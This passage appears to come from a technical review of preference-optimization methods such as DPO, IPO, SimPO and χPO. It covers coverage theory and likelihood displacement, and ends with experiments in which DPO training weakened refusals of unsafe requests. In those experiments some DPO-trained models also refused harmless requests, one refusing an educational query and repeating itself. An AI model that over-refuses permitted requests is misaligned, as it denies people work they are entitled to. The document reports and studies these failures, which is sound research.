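With global coverage, DPO's shortfall from the best possible value of the RLHF objective is at most proportional to C · √ε. Here ε is the average squared error of DPO's implicit reward, β · Δ(y) up to a constant for each prompt, on responses from the reference model. Song and colleagues prove that without global coverage, a small ε does not limit this shortfall. Their counterexample again has three responses, but the reference model never produces the third. Suppose β is 0.1 and the implicit reward is too low by 0.01 on each of the first two. Those two responses' probabilities then add up to e^(−0.01/0.1), or about 0.905, and the remaining 9.5% goes to the third, which makes the KL divergence from the reference model infinite. Song and colleagues prove a similar result for IPO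 and conjecture that it holds for other offline methods that compare responses.

Real language models give every text some probability, so the divergence stays finite, but C can be enormous. The compliant answer in the malware example had a log-probability of −30 under the reference model. A model that always gave this answer would have a ratio of e^30, or about 10 trillion, and a guarantee proportional to such a number has no practical value.

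Online RLHF needs less coverage because it computes the penalty on the model's own samples. If the reward model's scores lie between −R and R, the optimized model's KL divergence from the reference model is at most 2R/β, and only models within that distance need coverage. This result depends on bounded scores. An infinite score for the third response would make RLHF fail too, but developers routinely clip or normalize rewards. The remaining coverage requirement can still be hard to meet. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the limit is 20, which allows a model to always give a response that the reference model produces once in 485 million samples. Song and colleagues acknowledge that a bounded KL divergence can allow exponentially large errors.

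Their proposed remedy, Hybrid Preference Optimization, adds to DPO a KL penalty computed on unlabeled samples from the model. They tested it on summaries of Reddit posts with two models from the small, open Pythia family:

| Model size | Method | Win rate, judged by GPT-4 | KL divergence from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| 1.4 billion | Hybrid | 46.4% | 27.1 |
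| 2.8 billion | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8 billion | Hybrid | 50.5% | 49.0 |

The direct penalty kept the models closer to the reference and improved the summaries. But the test summaries came from the same task as the training data, so the experiment does not measure behavior in a new domain.

The counterexamples concern what the loss permits, but a neural network cannot change the probability of each response independently. Its responses share parameters, so training on one pair also affects others. Song and colleagues illustrate this with a model that scores three responses by a weighted sum of two features. The features are (1, 0) for the first response, (½, ½) for the second and (0, 1) for the third, and all three start with a probability of 1/3. Suppose the responses are, in order, a clear refusal, a vague reply and full compliance, and the only pair in the data marks the vague reply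 as better than compliance. Training raises the weight of the first feature relative to the second, which helps the clear refusal most. When the vague reply is about seven times as likely as compliance, the clear refusal has a probability of 0.87, the vague reply 0.12 and compliance 0.02. The preferred reply has become less likely, but most of the probability has moved to a better response that was absent from the data.

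This generalization works only because the features happen to correlate with quality. The same training would favor the first response even if it were worse than the vague reply.

### Replacing KL with a χ² penalty

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that KL divergence is the wrong penalty for learning from a fixed dataset. It averages the logarithm of the ratio π/π_ref, which grows slowly. The χ² (chi-squared) divergence grows much faster:

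D_χ²(π ‖ π_ref) = ½ · Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · (π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) − 1)².

Up to constants, this is the average of the ratio itself over the trained model's responses. If training raises the probability of a response from 0.001 to 0.5, that response adds 3.1 to the KL divergence but 250 to the average ratio.

The χ² divergence also bounds errors in the reward. Huang and colleagues prove that a reward model's error on another model's responses is at most proportional to √(1 + D_χ²) times its error on the reference model's responses. Penalizing χ² therefore discourages the trained model from moving to responses where the reward is unreliable.

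Their method, χPO, makes a small change to DPO. It replaces log z in the loss with z + log z, where z is the ratio π/π_ref, and clips very large margins. In the malware example with β = 0.1, the χPO loss is 0.414. If the log-probabilities of the refusal and the compliant answer both fall by 5, the χPO loss rises to 0.512, whereas DPO's loss stays at 0.513. The added z makes the loss depend on whether the refusal becomes more likely.

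The difference can be much larger for responses outside the data, as an example from Huang and colleagues illustrates. Suppose that the reference model produces:

- a standard refusal, with a reward of 0.5, half of the time;
- two rare answers, each with a probability of 0.005, of which one has a reward of 1 and the other a reward of 0;
- worthless text, with a reward of 0, the rest of the time.

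The model only has to learn which of the two rare answers is good. A dataset of 100 pairs has about a 13% chance of containing neither, and the learned reward may then favor the wrong one. With β = 0.1, the optimal model under DPO would give the bad answer 60% of the time, and its average reward would be 0.20, below the reference model's 0.26. Under χPO, the bad answer would have a probability of 3%, and the average reward would be 0.47. Adjusting β does not solve the problem for DPO, because a small β lets the model follow the wrong reward and a large β prevents it from learning much.

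χPO's guarantee compares the trained model with any other model π*. The shortfall in reward shrinks in proportion to √(C*/n), where n is the number of pairs and C* is the average ratio π*/π_ref over π*'s own responses. The data therefore need to cover only the model chosen for comparison, while DPO's guarantee depends on the worst-covered model that training could produce.

This result assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, that the response pairs come from the reference model, and that the network can represent the optimal solution. It also assumes that the implicit rewards are bounded for every possible response, including those absent from the data. This last assumption rules out many of the models that made DPO fail, whereas clipping the margin acts only on the pairs in the data. Huang and colleagues point out that the optimal model satisfies the assumption, but recognize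 that excluding all the other models may be hard in practice.

They prove that no algorithm can achieve this kind of guarantee without the Bradley–Terry assumption, for example when people's preferences form a cycle. They also find that adding a supervised loss to DPO does not solve the problem in general, and that the combination fails on a version of the example above. That result doesn't directly apply to CPO and ORPO, because the supervised loss in the analysis uses all of the reference model's responses, while theirs use only the preferred ones.

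In a test on Reddit summaries with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, χPO and DPO had similar win rates after one pass through the data (56.5% and 55.8%). After four passes, χPO's win rate had fallen to 48.0% and DPO's to 38.0%. This fits the prediction that χPO is less prone to overfitting, but the test, like the hybrid method's, involved no new domain.

### DPO's implicit reward on new responses

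A DPO-trained model can also act as a reward model, since β · Δ(y) scores any response. Rafailov and colleagues left open how well models trained this way generalize compared with those trained on an explicit reward, though their initial results suggested similar performance. But *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) concludes that the implicit reward struggles to generalize, especially under distribution shift. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) examines this weakness, and *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) looks for its causes.

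The coverage results suggest part of an explanation. According to Song and colleagues, DPO is equivalent to RLHF only if its implicit reward is correct for every prompt and response. Training on a finite dataset can at best make that reward accurate on average for responses like those in the data. An explicit reward model has the same limitation, but its scores are easy to clip, whereas DPO's implicit reward depends on a ratio of two probabilities, which has no natural limit. Raheja and Pochhi add that the implicit reward is poorly calibrated for responses that the reference model rarely produces. These may include some of the responses that matter most under distribution shift.

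A reward can rank new pairs correctly even when the model rarely produces the preferred response. Suppose that on a new harmful prompt, training raised the probability of refusing from 0.001 to 0.01 and lowered the probability of complying from 0.9 to 0.8. The implicit reward ranks the refusal higher because it measures change relative to the reference model, but the model still complies 80% of the time.

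### When the reference model ranks a pair wrongly

The difference between change and final behavior also affects training. If the reference model gives the dispreferred response a higher probability than the preferred one, DPO's loss can become small before the trained model has reversed that order. Yuan, Yu and colleagues call this premature satisfaction in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization* (2026). In their example, the log-ratio of the preferred to the dispreferred response is −3 under the reference model and −1 under the trained model. The trained model still ranks the pair wrongly, but because the log-ratio has risen by 2, DPO with β = 1 gives the pair a training weight of only 0.12. A loss without the reference model would give it a weight of 0.73.

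The size of this effect depends on β. At β = 0.1, a common setting, the two weights would be 0.45 and 0.52, so only pairs with much larger log-ratios would lose most of their influence. Such log-ratios occur with long responses, whose total log-probabilities can differ by tens.

Wrongly ranked pairs are common. Yuan and colleagues measured three versions of Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. Even the version with the fewest errors, which had been trained with SimPO, ranked about 45% of the pairs wrongly. This figure is based on total log-probabilities, so it includes pairs in which the preferred response is less likely only because it is longer.

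Their fix, Hybrid-DPO, keeps the reference model's log-ratio when it is positive and replaces it with zero when it is negative:

L = −log σ( β[ log(π(y_w|x)/π(y_l|x)) − max(0, log(π_ref(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_l|x))) ] ).

This method and the one by Song and colleagues are both abbreviated HyPO. With otherwise identical settings, the trained model ranked 60.4% of held-out pairs correctly, compared with 55.9% for DPO. An AI judge preferred its responses to DPO's in 55.9% of cases. The full method, which adds a better reference model and an extra margin, gained an average of 8.9 points over DPO on a chat benchmark with Llama-3 models. Without these two additions, the gain was 4.7 points.

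Removing the reference model would also prevent premature satisfaction. Yuan and colleagues object that this markedly reduces robustness, but they cite other work for the claim and do not test it. In their chat benchmarks, SimPO, which uses no reference model, usually outperformed DPO. Their experiments therefore provide little evidence on whether a reference model helps a disposition survive distribution shift.

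Label noise is a better-supported reason to keep the reference model. If an annotator marks a harmful answer as preferred by mistake, a well-behaved reference model will rank that answer lower, contrary to the label, and DPO's weaker training signal on that pair will limit the effect of the error. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their fix may amplify such errors.

### Predictions for each objective

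Each loss constrains certain quantities on the training data and leaves others free:

| Objective | Constrained on the training data | Left free by the loss |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | Probability of each good response | How the remaining probability is divided |
| DPO | Ratio of the two responses relative to the reference, with no upper limit | Both probabilities, as long as the ratio holds, and all unlisted responses |
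| IPO | The same ratio, with a fixed target | The same as for DPO |
| KTO | Change in each response relative to an estimated average change | Most unlisted responses |
| SimPO | Gap between the average log-probabilities per token | Overall distance from the starting model |
| CPO | Ratio of the two responses and probability of the preferred one | Unlisted responses and distance from the starting model |
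| ORPO | Odds ratio and probability of the preferred response | The same as for CPO |

KTO's loss includes an estimate of the KL divergence, but that estimate does not use the model's own samples either.

These constraints lead to a few predictions. When preferences are nearly unanimous and training is long, IPO should drift less than DPO. CPO and ORPO should be better than DPO at keeping the refusals in their training data likely. That protection is strongest at the start of a response. If a refusal's first token has probability 0.9, all other openings share the remaining 0.1, but the complete refusal may still have a tiny probability, with most of the rest spread over other responses. SimPO should be the most sensitive to the learning rate and the length of training, since nothing in its loss keeps the model near its starting point.

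Actual training differs from the theory in ways that could weaken these predictions. The results on unanimous preferences describe the minimum of the loss, which a single pass through the data with a small learning rate may never approach. The coverage theorems assume that the responses come from the reference model, but public datasets often contain responses from other models.

The theorems also apply to performance on prompts from the training distribution, so they cover new responses to familiar kinds of requests. When a model is trained on cybercrime prompts and tested on violence prompts, the dataset contains no responses to the test prompts. The outcome then depends on how the network generalizes from one topic to the other, and the theory does not rank the seven objectives on that test.

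## Small experiments on likelihood displacement

Under likelihood displacement, preferred responses become less likely even as the loss falls. To see where the lost probability goes, researchers have run experiments small enough to follow individual tokens, some with a single prompt and one-word answers.

### The mechanism with three tokens

To choose the next token, a language model turns the text so far into a list of numbers called the hidden state. Each token in the vocabulary has its own list of the same length, called its unembedding. A token's score is the inner product of the two lists, found by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. The model then exponentiates each score and divides it by the sum of all the exponentiated scores to get the token's probability.

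Suppose that a model has three tokens and that the hidden state is (2, 4). "No" has the unembedding (−1, 1), so its score is −2 + 4 = 2. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the hidden state in the direction that separates their scores fastest. This direction is the difference between their unembeddings, (−1, 1) − (−1.5, 1) = (0.5, 0). A total step of 2 in that direction takes the hidden state to (3, 4):

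| Token | Unembedding | Score before | Probability before | Score after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | (−1, 1) | 2 | 0.665 | 1 | 0.45 |
| Never | (−1.5, 1) | 1 | 0.245 | −0.5 | 0.10 |
| Yes | (1, −0.5) | 0 | 0.090 | 1 | 0.45 |

"No" was 2.7 times as likely as "Never" and is now 4.5 times as likely. With β = 0.1, the DPO loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.668. But "No" has become less likely, and "Yes" is five times as likely as before. The vectors for "No" and "Never" have the same second coordinate, which cancels when one vector is subtracted from the other. The hidden state therefore moves only along the first coordinate, where "Yes" has the highest value.

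A pair with opposite meanings has a different effect. The difference between "No" and "Yes" is (−2, 1.5), and a step of 0.5 in that direction moves the hidden state from (2, 4) to (1, 4.75). The probability of "No" again falls slightly, to 0.62, but this time "Never" rises to 0.376 and "Yes" falls to 0.004. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

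Both examples keep the unembeddings fixed. Training them too would raise the preferred token's probability, and with these numbers the rise would be larger than the fall. Razin and colleagues prove that when a model trains on one pair of single tokens and only the unembeddings change, the preferred token never becomes less likely. Displacement in that setting therefore depends on the hidden state changing.

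### Training on a single prompt

In a paper first posted in October 2024, Razin and colleagues looked for this effect in OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B. Each prompt contained a statement and asked whether the model would say it, and the model answered with one token. They fine-tuned each model on 1,000 such prompts, then ran DPO for 100 steps on a single random prompt. They did ten runs for each pair of answers and excluded any run in which the loss rose at any step.

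| Model | Training pair | Largest fall in the preferred token's probability | Tokens with a different meaning that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | None reported |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | None reported |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | Yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | None reported |
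| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

Earlier work had attributed displacement to limited model capacity, to having many training examples or output tokens, or to the SFT stage before DPO. The preferred token lost probability even when an 8-billion-parameter model was trained to prefer one token for one prompt, so neither of the first two causes is necessary. It also lost probability in models that had skipped SFT.

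The table shows the largest fall between any two steps, and some of the preferred tokens recovered. By step 100, the average probability of "Sure" in Llama-3-8B was 0.86 higher than at the start of DPO, and that of "No" in Gemma-2B was 0.84 higher. Some gains by tokens with the opposite meaning were also brief. In OLMo-1B, "Yes" had gained an average of 0.40 by step 5 in all eight stable runs, but by step 25 the token that had gained the most was "no" with a space in front, which is a separate token. Where the preferred token stayed low to the end, most of the probability it lost had gone to another spelling of the same answer.

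The unembeddings of the real models resemble those in the three-token example. In Gemma-2B, the difference between the unembeddings of "No" and "Never" had a component of length 0.16 along "No" and one of length 3.14 at right angles to it, so very little of the push was toward "No".

With IPO, the probability of "No" in OLMo-1B fell from 0.88 to 0.01 and "Yes" gained probability, as with DPO. In the other five cases, the falls were at most 0.25. Razin and colleagues used a learning rate one-tenth as high for IPO because higher rates made training unstable, so the comparison does not show whether these small falls come from IPO's fixed target or from the lower learning rate.

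### Similar pairs and the CHES score

Longer responses have a hidden state at every token position. Razin and colleagues derived a measure of similarity from these, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

CHES = ⟨H_w, H_l⟩ − ‖H_w‖².

H_w is the sum of the hidden states over the positions of the preferred response, and H_l is the same sum for the dispreferred response. The score is the inner product of H_w and H_l minus the squared length of H_w. For example, if H_w is (2, 1), the score is 7 − 5 = 2 when H_l is (3, 1) and 0 − 5 = −5 when H_l is (−1, 2). A higher score means the two responses are more similar and predicts a larger fall in the preferred response's probability.

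The score simplifies the formula for how the preferred response's log-probability changes during training. In the full formula, each inner product between two hidden states has its own coefficient, which depends on the model's predictions. On average, more than 69% of these coefficients were positive, so the score sets them all to one.

To test the score, the researchers ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by it and took five subsets of 512 pairs, from the lowest scores to the highest. They then trained a model with DPO on each subset separately. The higher a subset's scores, the more probability its preferred responses lost, though in the lowest-scoring subset they became more likely. Two other measures of similarity, the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other and the inner product of their final hidden states, did not predict displacement.

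CHES partly measures length. Hidden states from different responses nearly always have a positive inner product, so a longer dispreferred response adds more positive terms to the score. In one high-scoring pair, both responses were tutorials on a fishtail braid, but the preferred one was 268 tokens long and the dispreferred one was 564. Razin and colleagues therefore also defined a length-normalized version, which averages the hidden states instead of summing them.

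Other pairs in the dataset can add to the displacement. For single-token answers, the theory predicts that training on one prompt also moves probability toward its preferred answer on another prompt if the two prompts' hidden states have a positive inner product. All the prompts Razin and colleagues checked in their one-token dataset met this condition. Training on harmless requests where "Sure" is the preferred answer can therefore make "Sure" more likely on harmful ones. The same mechanism can spread refusals from one harmful request to another.

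### The refusal experiment

Razin and colleagues then trained two chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to refuse unsafe requests. They took 435 prompts from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of such requests, and used 85% for training and the rest for testing. Each model generated two responses to every prompt. A judge model labeled them as refusals or non-refusals, and refusals were always preferred over non-refusals. If both responses had the same label, a separate reward model determined which was preferred.

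The models were already fairly safe, so both responses were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts. The models were therefore trained mostly to prefer one refusal to another, much like preferring "No" to "Never".

After one pass of DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% in Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The drops were similar on the held-out prompts, which came from the same benchmark, so the experiment does not test a new domain. It shows that a disposition can weaken on the training prompts themselves, even when the training data are meant only to strengthen it.

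The size of the drop may depend on the settings. Razin and colleagues tried several learning rates and used the largest one at which the loss still fell, which was 50 times the rate in their main single-prompt experiments. They do not claim that DPO always has this effect, and they point out that developers have used DPO successfully on many models.

The experiments compared three remedies. The first added a supervised term to DPO. The second kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalized CHES scores, about 18 pairs. The third used different data, in which every prompt had a refusal paired with a compliant answer. Human raters provided the labels, and a range of models generated the responses.

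| Training | Change in log-probability of preferred responses, Gemma-2B-IT | Same, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Effect on refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | Large drop |
| DPO with supervised term | +20.2 | +28.6 | No drop |
| DPO, 5% lowest CHES | −45.7 | −27.7 | Larger rise than with the supervised term |
| DPO, human-labeled pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | No drop |

Filtering raised refusal rates more than the supervised term did, even though Razin and colleagues chose that term's weight to maximize the refusal rate on the training prompts. But the preferred responses still became much less likely with filtering. The filter tends to keep pairs of one refusal and one compliant answer, and training on such pairs can move probability from one refusal to others, as in the "No" over "Yes" example. The log-probability of the preferred responses therefore does not reliably indicate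 how often a model refuses.

Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but keeping more made refusal rates drop again. Training only on pairs of two non-refusals also lowered refusal rates, so pairs of two refusals were not the only cause.

### The squeezing effect

Another explanation is based only on the push against the dispreferred response. Lowering the log-probability of one token lowers its score and raises the score of each other token in proportion to its own current probability, so the model's top choice gains the most. Yi Ren and Danica Sutherland called this the squeezing effect, and Ren's thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), also covers it.

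Suppose that four tokens have probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01, and that training pushes down the last one:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| After pushing D down | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.002 |
| After pushing C up and D down | 0.61 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.003 |

D's probability could fall by at most 0.01, but A's rose by 0.10, with most of the gain coming from B and C. Unlikely dispreferred responses are therefore a particular concern, and fixed datasets often contain them because other models wrote the responses. If the model's most likely response to a harmful prompt is to comply, pushing down an unlikely answer could make compliance more common.

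Ren and Sutherland proposed that squeezing explains why preferred responses lose probability under DPO. Razin and colleagues object that the preferred response can't lose probability in the simple model behind this account, where the hidden state is fixed, because DPO also pushes the preferred response up and the two pushes cancel for every other token. In the last row of the table, where the pair prefers C to D, the scores of A and B don't change and C gains. Squeezing correctly describes the push against D, but it explains displacement under DPO only if the hidden state also changes.

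Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, also argue that the lost probability goes mainly to the model's most likely response. They tested this on one question, "11 × 12 = ?", with a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. They sampled 500 responses, then used five likely correct ones as preferred and five incorrect ones as dispreferred. The model's most likely response was in neither group. DPO made the preferred responses more likely and the dispreferred ones less likely, but the most likely response also gained probability. This supports their claim for one question, but it does not show preferred responses losing probability.

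Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, tracked the combined probability of both responses in a pair. They trained another 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model for 100 passes over 1% of UltraFeedback. Under DPO both responses became less likely, so their combined probability gradually fell. The lost probability must have gone to responses outside the pairs, but the measurement does not show whether those were better or worse. Cho and colleagues infer that similar responses probably also lost probability. That would matter more for behavior, because two exact texts usually have a tiny share of the total probability.

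### Which objectives are exposed

The losses differ in how strongly they push on each response. Let g_w and g_l be the gradients of the two log-probabilities, that is, the directions in parameter space that raise each one fastest. After a small training step on a single pair, the preferred response's log-probability changes in proportion to

a‖g_w‖² − b⟨g_w, g_l⟩,

where a and b are the weights that the loss gives to the preferred and the dispreferred response. The preferred response loses probability if the overlap ⟨g_w, g_l⟩ is more than a/b times ‖g_w‖². The ratio a/b therefore measures how much similarity between the two responses a loss can tolerate.

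For DPO and IPO, a and b are equal (as long as the pair is short of IPO's target), so the ratio is 1. The reference model affects the size of the step but not this ratio. Razin and colleagues apply their theory to both losses for any choice of reference model, and extend it to losses with supervised terms and to SimPO. They leave ORPO and KTO to future work, but the ratio follows from the formulas. With the settings used earlier for the malware pair, the ratios are:

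| Objective | Ratio a/b |
|---|---|
| DPO, IPO | 1 |
| KTO | About 1 |
| SimPO | 4 |
| ORPO | About 40 |
| CPO | About 100 |
| SFT | No limit, since b is zero |

SimPO's ratio is the length of the dispreferred response divided by the length of the preferred one, here 40/10 = 4. If the refusal had 40 tokens and the compliant answer 10, the ratio would be 0.25, and SimPO would be more exposed to displacement than DPO. A longer dispreferred response also tends to have a larger overlap, so some of SimPO's apparent protection for short refusals only offsets that larger overlap. Removing the reference model does not by itself prevent displacement.

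CPO and ORPO have high ratios because of their supervised term. The refusal experiment gives indirect evidence that this term is enough to prevent a collapse. Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a supervised term weighted at 0.1, which gives a ratio of 3 at the start of training. The preferred responses became more likely and refusals did not drop. CPO and ORPO have much higher ratios on the malware pair, so they would probably avoid a collapse on similar data. But these calculations cover only one pair and a small step of plain gradient descent. Results could differ for other pairs in the dataset or with the optimizers developers normally use.

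IPO had the same problem as DPO on the refusal data. The log-probability of the preferred responses fell by 73.4 in Gemma-2B-IT and 65.9 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Razin and colleagues set τ to 0.01, which makes the target margin 50, so the target did little to limit how far training widened the margin between preferred and dispreferred responses. The supervised term also prevented this fall, but it must be large enough relative to the preference term, and because IPO's loss is on a larger scale, it needed a weight of 1,000.

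In the small Qwen experiment, Cho and colleagues found that DPO with a large supervised term pushed the probability of the preferred responses toward 100% and moved the model far from its reference in KL divergence. Training for one hundred passes over a small dataset encourages such overfitting. Still, the result shows that a loss can keep the preferred responses likely without keeping the model close to its reference.

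### Evidence that the push helps generalization

Displacement moves probability to responses outside the preference data, which is where all the good responses to new prompts are. In Song and colleagues' example, training a model to prefer a vague reply over compliance mainly made a clear refusal more likely. Lowering the probability of dispreferred responses might therefore help a model generalize.

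In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this by splitting DPO's gradient into two parts, one that raises the probability of preferred responses and one that lowers the probability of dispreferred ones. They trained models with DPO on UltraFeedback and recorded the final model's responses to unseen prompts. Using checkpoints saved during training, they then calculated whether each part of the gradient had moved the model toward or away from those responses.

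On new prompts from UltraFeedback itself, the push toward preferred responses accounted for most of the model's movement toward its final answers. On prompts from another dataset of helpfulness requests, this push moved the model toward its final answers early in training, while the push against dispreferred responses moved it away. Later in training, these effects reversed. The pattern appeared in both Pythia-2.8B and Qwen3-1.7B. Wang and colleagues suggest that the push against dispreferred responses may contribute to DPO's advantage over SFT on unfamiliar prompts.

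Their method measures movement toward whatever the final model writes, good or bad. If DPO had made a model comply with harmful requests, the same calculation could attribute the compliance to the push against dispreferred responses. They also ran DPO without the push against dispreferred responses early on, and separately without the push toward preferred ones later. Both changes lowered the model's win rate, but neither removed the late push against dispreferred responses, the one that might improve answers to unfamiliar prompts. The prompts they used were about helpfulness, so the result may not apply to refusal or abstention.

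### Proposed repairs

Bounded DPO, from Cho and colleagues, limits how much the loss can gain from suppressing the dispreferred response. It replaces π(y_l|x) in DPO's loss with a mixture of the trained model and the reference model:

π_mix(y_l|x) = λ · π(y_l|x) + (1 − λ) · π_ref(y_l|x).

With λ = 0.5, the mixture starts equal to the reference probability and can't fall below half of it. If the loss on a pair falls below its starting value, the ratio π(y_w|x)/π_mix(y_l|x) must have risen. The denominator can at most halve, so the preferred response must keep at least half of its starting probability. In the malware example, the refusal's log-probability could fall by at most 0.69, whereas DPO's loss did not change when both log-probabilities fell by 5. The guarantee covers only training on a single pair, because with many pairs the average loss can fall while some individual losses rise.

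Cho and colleagues compared this method with several others, including DPO-Positive, which adds a penalty when the preferred response becomes less likely than under the reference model. They tested instruction following on IFEval, which has 541 prompts, and mathematics on GSM8K:

| Method | IFEval, 0.5 billion parameters | IFEval, 7 billion | GSM8K, 0.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.25 | 72.73 | 27.45 |
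| DPO with supervised term | 25.95 | 73.53 | 26.91 |
| DPO-Positive | 26.46 | 72.46 | 29.04 |
| ORPO | 25.81 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Bounded DPO | 27.15 | 74.28 | 29.95 |

Bounded DPO came first on all three tests, but each score comes from one training run. IFEval has 541 prompts, so sampling error alone is roughly two points, about the size of Bounded DPO's lead over DPO on that test.

Jian and colleagues combine SFT and DPO in one procedure and add a penalty whenever g_l is longer than g_w. If g_w is longer, the overlap can't exceed ‖g_w‖², so a small DPO step on that pair can't lower the preferred response's likelihood. They report better results than DPO on reasoning and summarization.

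Controlled DPO, from Wang and colleagues, begins training with only the push toward preferred responses, then gradually shifts until only the push against dispreferred ones remains. Across three training runs per model, its average win rate on AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark, was higher than DPO's for Pythia-2.8B, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama3-8B.

This is almost the opposite of bounded DPO, which restrains the push against dispreferred responses throughout training. At the end of controlled DPO's schedule, the weight a is zero, so any positive overlap lowers the likelihood of the preferred response. That may be harmless in general chat, where many answers are acceptable. But on data like the SORRY-Bench pairs, where most dispreferred responses were also refusals, the final stage would push directly against refusing.

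## Experiments on the strength of regularization toward the reference model

A stronger pull toward the reference model preserves whatever that model already does, good or bad. Suppose that refusing a harmful request earns a reward of 1 and complying earns 0. In the exact solution of the RLHF problem with β = 1, a reference model that refuses 90% of the time ends up refusing 96% of the time, while one that refuses 10% of the time reaches only 23%. With β = 0.1, both would refuse more than 99.9% of the time.

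Suppose the learned reward is wrong in a new domain and favors complying by the same amount. The model that started out refusing 90% of the time would still refuse 77% of the time with β = 1, but almost never with β = 0.1. Strong regularization protects a disposition the reference model already has and makes one it lacks slower to learn. This calculation assumes that β controls the distance from the reference model. DPO's loss does not ensure this, because it depends only on the responses in the dataset.

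### Confident errors at three values of β

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, varied β and kept the rest of the training the same. They trained Mistral-7B-Instruct with DPO for one pass over 3,000 UltraFeedback pairs, then asked it 22,267 factual questions from two trivia collections. They counted confident hallucinations, which are wrong answers whose tokens have a geometric mean probability of at least 0.95. A system that abstains when the model's confidence is low will not catch these errors. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy.

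| Model | Confident hallucinations | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 1,615 | 47.8% | 0.357 |
| DPO, β = 0.20 | 1,595 | 47.4% | 0.370 |
| DPO, β = 0.10 | 1,630 | 47.2% | 0.377 |
| DPO, β = 0.05 | 1,701 | 46.8% | 0.389 |
| SimPO, γ = 1 | 1,687 | 45.4% | 0.390 |

All three measures improve as β rises, but the effect is small. Raising β from 0.05 to 0.20 reduces the number of confident hallucinations by 106, or about 0.5% of the questions. A second DPO run at β = 0.10, apparently with the same settings, gave 1,641, so the drop of 106 is probably more than noise between runs. Replacing UltraFeedback with HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations from Anthropic, changed the count by almost as much, from 1,630 to 1,718. Training for eight passes instead of one raised it to 2,409, an increase about seven times as large as the drop from raising β.

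The calibration figures are less trustworthy. For one pass of DPO with 1,630 confident hallucinations, the paper reports a calibration error of 0.377 in one table and 0.282 in another. This difference is about five times the whole effect of β.

The reference model was also overconfident before DPO began. In a separate comparison, the base version of Mistral-7B made 97 confident hallucinations and the instruction-tuned version made 1,366. Keeping a model close to the instruction-tuned version preserves most of those errors.

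Huang, Li and colleagues conclude from SimPO's results that a reference model has a stabilizing role. SimPO had the lowest accuracy, but DPO with β = 0.05 hallucinated confidently more often than SimPO and had almost the same calibration error. Removing the reference model was therefore no worse than lowering β on these two measures. They also tested only one SimPO setting, under the same training conditions as DPO, although SimPO is more sensitive to the learning rate.

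In long training runs, limiting the margin had a larger effect than changing β. The modified DPO stops training on a pair once its margin reaches a ceiling, which is lower when the reference model is less certain of its answer. With this method, the count stayed between 1,591 and 1,599 at all three values of β. After ten passes through the data it was 1,480, compared with 2,137 for ordinary DPO. This fits the theoretical case for a bounded margin, though the experiment did not include IPO.

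### Harmlessness and over-refusal

In harmlessness training, the reference model often has the unwanted behavior. Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, fine-tuned eight base models of 7 to 12 billion parameters on Alpaca, a dataset of general instructions. The resulting reference models complied with many harmful requests but rarely refused harmless ones. Cherednichenko and Klypa then trained these models on PKU-SafeRLHF with DPO, IPO, SafeDPO or their own method, Suan.

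SafeDPO is a version of DPO that uses safety labels. It reverses a preference pair if the preferred response is unsafe and the other is safe, and discards the pair if both are unsafe. It also requires a larger margin when only one response is safe.

The test prompts came from other datasets. HarmBench contains harmful requests, OR-Bench contains harmless requests that look harmful, and MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. An AI judge scored the quality of answers to ordinary instructions from 1 to 5. Averaged over the eight models, the results were:

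| Method | Attack success, HarmBench | Over-refusal, OR-Bench | Answer quality | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT (reference) | 39.6% | 1.9% | 4.31 | 59.0% |
| DPO | 4.8% | 31.7% | 3.93 | 54.6% |
| IPO | 26.3% | 4.0% | 4.30 | 58.3% |
| SafeDPO | 5.1% | 20.6% | 3.15 | 49.9% |
| Suan | 11.6% | 4.0% | 4.37 | 57.7% |

IPO stayed close to the reference model on every measure, including harmful compliance. DPO models learned to refuse harmful requests but also began to refuse many harmless ones. When asked how to create a harmless virtual virus for educational purposes, one DPO model refused and then repeated its refusal word for word. SafeDPO's low attack success is hard to interpret because some of its models wrote answers so poor that they would be of little use for any request.

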